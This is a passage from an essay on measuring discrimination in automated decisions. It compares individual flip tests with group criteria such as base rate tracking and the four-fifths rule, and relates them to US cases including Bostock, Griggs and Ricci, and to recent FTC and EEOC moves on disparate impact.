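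According to Eva, this problem doesn't arise for groups because each has a base rate, the share of its members who actually have the predicted outcome. Eva proposes a criterion called base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates. If 40% of one group and 30% of another default on loans, their average scores should differ by 10 percentage points.

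Eva then goes through six kinds of discrimination that Dwork and colleagues wanted their condition to catch, including open discrimination and redlining (refusing services to certain neighbourhoods as a substitute for race). Base rate tracking does about as well as the Lipschitz condition on four of them. It misses the other two, in which a company deliberately favours unqualified members of a group or rejects a qualified person from outside the group as a token. Eva replies that other group criteria, such as equal error rates, would catch realistic versions of these two.

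This reply does not cover flips that cancel out. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans. In each group, 50 are engineers and 50 are nurses, and half of each profession would repay. A classifier approves every male engineer and every female nurse and refuses everyone else. It approves 50% of each sex, including half of those who would repay and half of those who wouldn't. Statistical parity, equal error rates and base rate tracking all hold, but changing an applicant's sex always changes the decision. The flip test reveals this without dividing applicants by profession, while a tester comparing group rates would have to think of comparing men and women within one profession.

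The COMPAS model in Barach's audit is a second problem for the argument. A standard logistic regression with race among its inputs gives each racial group an average score equal to its base rate in the training data, because of how the method fits its weights. The model should therefore very nearly meet Eva's criterion. Yet it denied about 4.5% of Black defendants a favourable rating because of their race alone.

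Eva's objection to similarity is strong against the Lipschitz condition but weaker against the flip test, which needs only a list of protected attributes. The flip test still has a version of the problem, because someone has to decide whether attributes such as postcode should change along with race.

### Evidence from a single pair

Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, propose a formal difference between individual and group measures of fairness. Decisions about a small number of people can prove individual unfairness, regardless of how everyone else is treated. Under the Lipschitz condition or the flip test, two people are enough. No fixed number of people is enough to prove a group disparity, because decisions about others might balance it out.

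They illustrate this with a rejected university applicant. If the applicant later gets an excellent degree elsewhere, that suggests the university made a mistake. If the applicant can name a classmate with lower grades whom the university accepted, that is evidence of unfair treatment.

They also argue that a measure should identify who was mistreated, which the Lipschitz condition does not do. The individual discrimination rate does not do this either, unless the tester also reports the direction of each flip.

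Testers can wrongly dismiss flips because of their direction. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) describes models that gave white people better predictions when their race was changed to Black, and Black people worse ones when it was changed to white. The paper concludes that the models are not discriminatory and may instead show "reverse discrimination". But the predictions depended on race in both cases, which is what a flip test measures, and the direction shows whom the models disadvantaged.

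The flip test's clearest practical advantage is that it produces a list of affected people. Barach ranked the census decisions by how much the protected attributes changed the score, and found that reviewing the top 5% would uncover 55% of the harmful flips, compared with 6% when reviewing people by group membership. The ranking is hardly necessary, though, because the two runs that produce it already show which 0.9% of decisions are harmful flips, and a reviewer could read those.

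Some testers report both measures. *AgentFairBench* reports the flip rate and the gap in favourable decisions for AI agents, along with differences between groups in how often an agent asks for more information before deciding. An agent that demands more documents from one group can treat that group worse even if the final decisions are the same.

### How US law treats the two measures

US employment law has a counterpart to each measure. Disparate treatment is close to what a flip test detects. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court said that the usual test of cause in such cases, the but-for test, is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An attribute is a but-for cause if the outcome would have been different without it.

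The court also considered an employer who fires a woman for not being feminine enough and a man for not being masculine enough. This employer may treat men and women about equally as groups, but the court reasoned that firing both doubles its liability instead of avoiding it. The individual discrimination rate follows the same logic by adding flips in both directions instead of letting them cancel out.

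A single pair of near-identical applications can matter in practice. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US laws against job discrimination, sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup over software that rejected older applicants. According to the agency, one rejected applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and the company offered an interview. The company settled in 2023, in what Barach describes as the agency's first settlement over automated rejection.

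The law does not set an acceptable individual discrimination rate. A person who lost a job because of race can sue even if the software's rate is far below 1%. A flip shows only that the software's output depends on the attribute, so a court would still have to consider how the employer used that output.

Disparate impact is the legal counterpart of group disparity. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where an employer required a high school diploma and test scores for jobs that did not need them. A flip test would not have detected the disparate impact, because the requirement was the same for everyone. An employer can defend such a rule by showing that the job requires it, so a gap between groups does not by itself prove a violation.

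Federal guidelines from 1978 treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact, a threshold known as the four-fifths rule. Because the rule uses a ratio, it can disagree with the difference between the same two rates. Selection rates of 62% and 58% differ by four points but pass, with a ratio of 0.94, while rates of 3% and 2% differ by only one point but fail, with a ratio of 0.67. Both of Barach's models fail the rule, and correcting every flip would not change that.

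New York City's Local Law 144 also relies on group figures. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must have the tools independently audited every year and publish selection rates and impact ratios for sex, race and ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio and requires no flip test. An employer whose tool behaved like the decision tree in the Themis results could therefore publish an almost perfect impact ratio for sex, even though changing an applicant's sex would change the decision in one case out of nine.

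Federal agencies have moved away from disparate impact. In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, cut back its use of the concept (Appel, *FTC pares back disparate impact*, 2026). According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the agency argued that such cases exceed its authority and in effect force companies to make decisions based on race. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on the subject, apparently the ones that contain the four-fifths rule. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers could still sue if the guidelines were withdrawn.

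The FTC's argument is right about closing a gap by using a lower cutoff for one race. The 1991 law already forbids employers to adjust scores or cutoffs on employment tests by race or sex. But an employer can also narrow the gap by dropping a requirement that the job does not need, as in *Griggs*, without any decision depending on an applicant's race.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because the Black candidates had done poorly. The court held that an employer needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact before it discards results for that reason. An employer is therefore legally safer if it measures group disparity and removes unnecessary proxies before it uses the software on real applicants.
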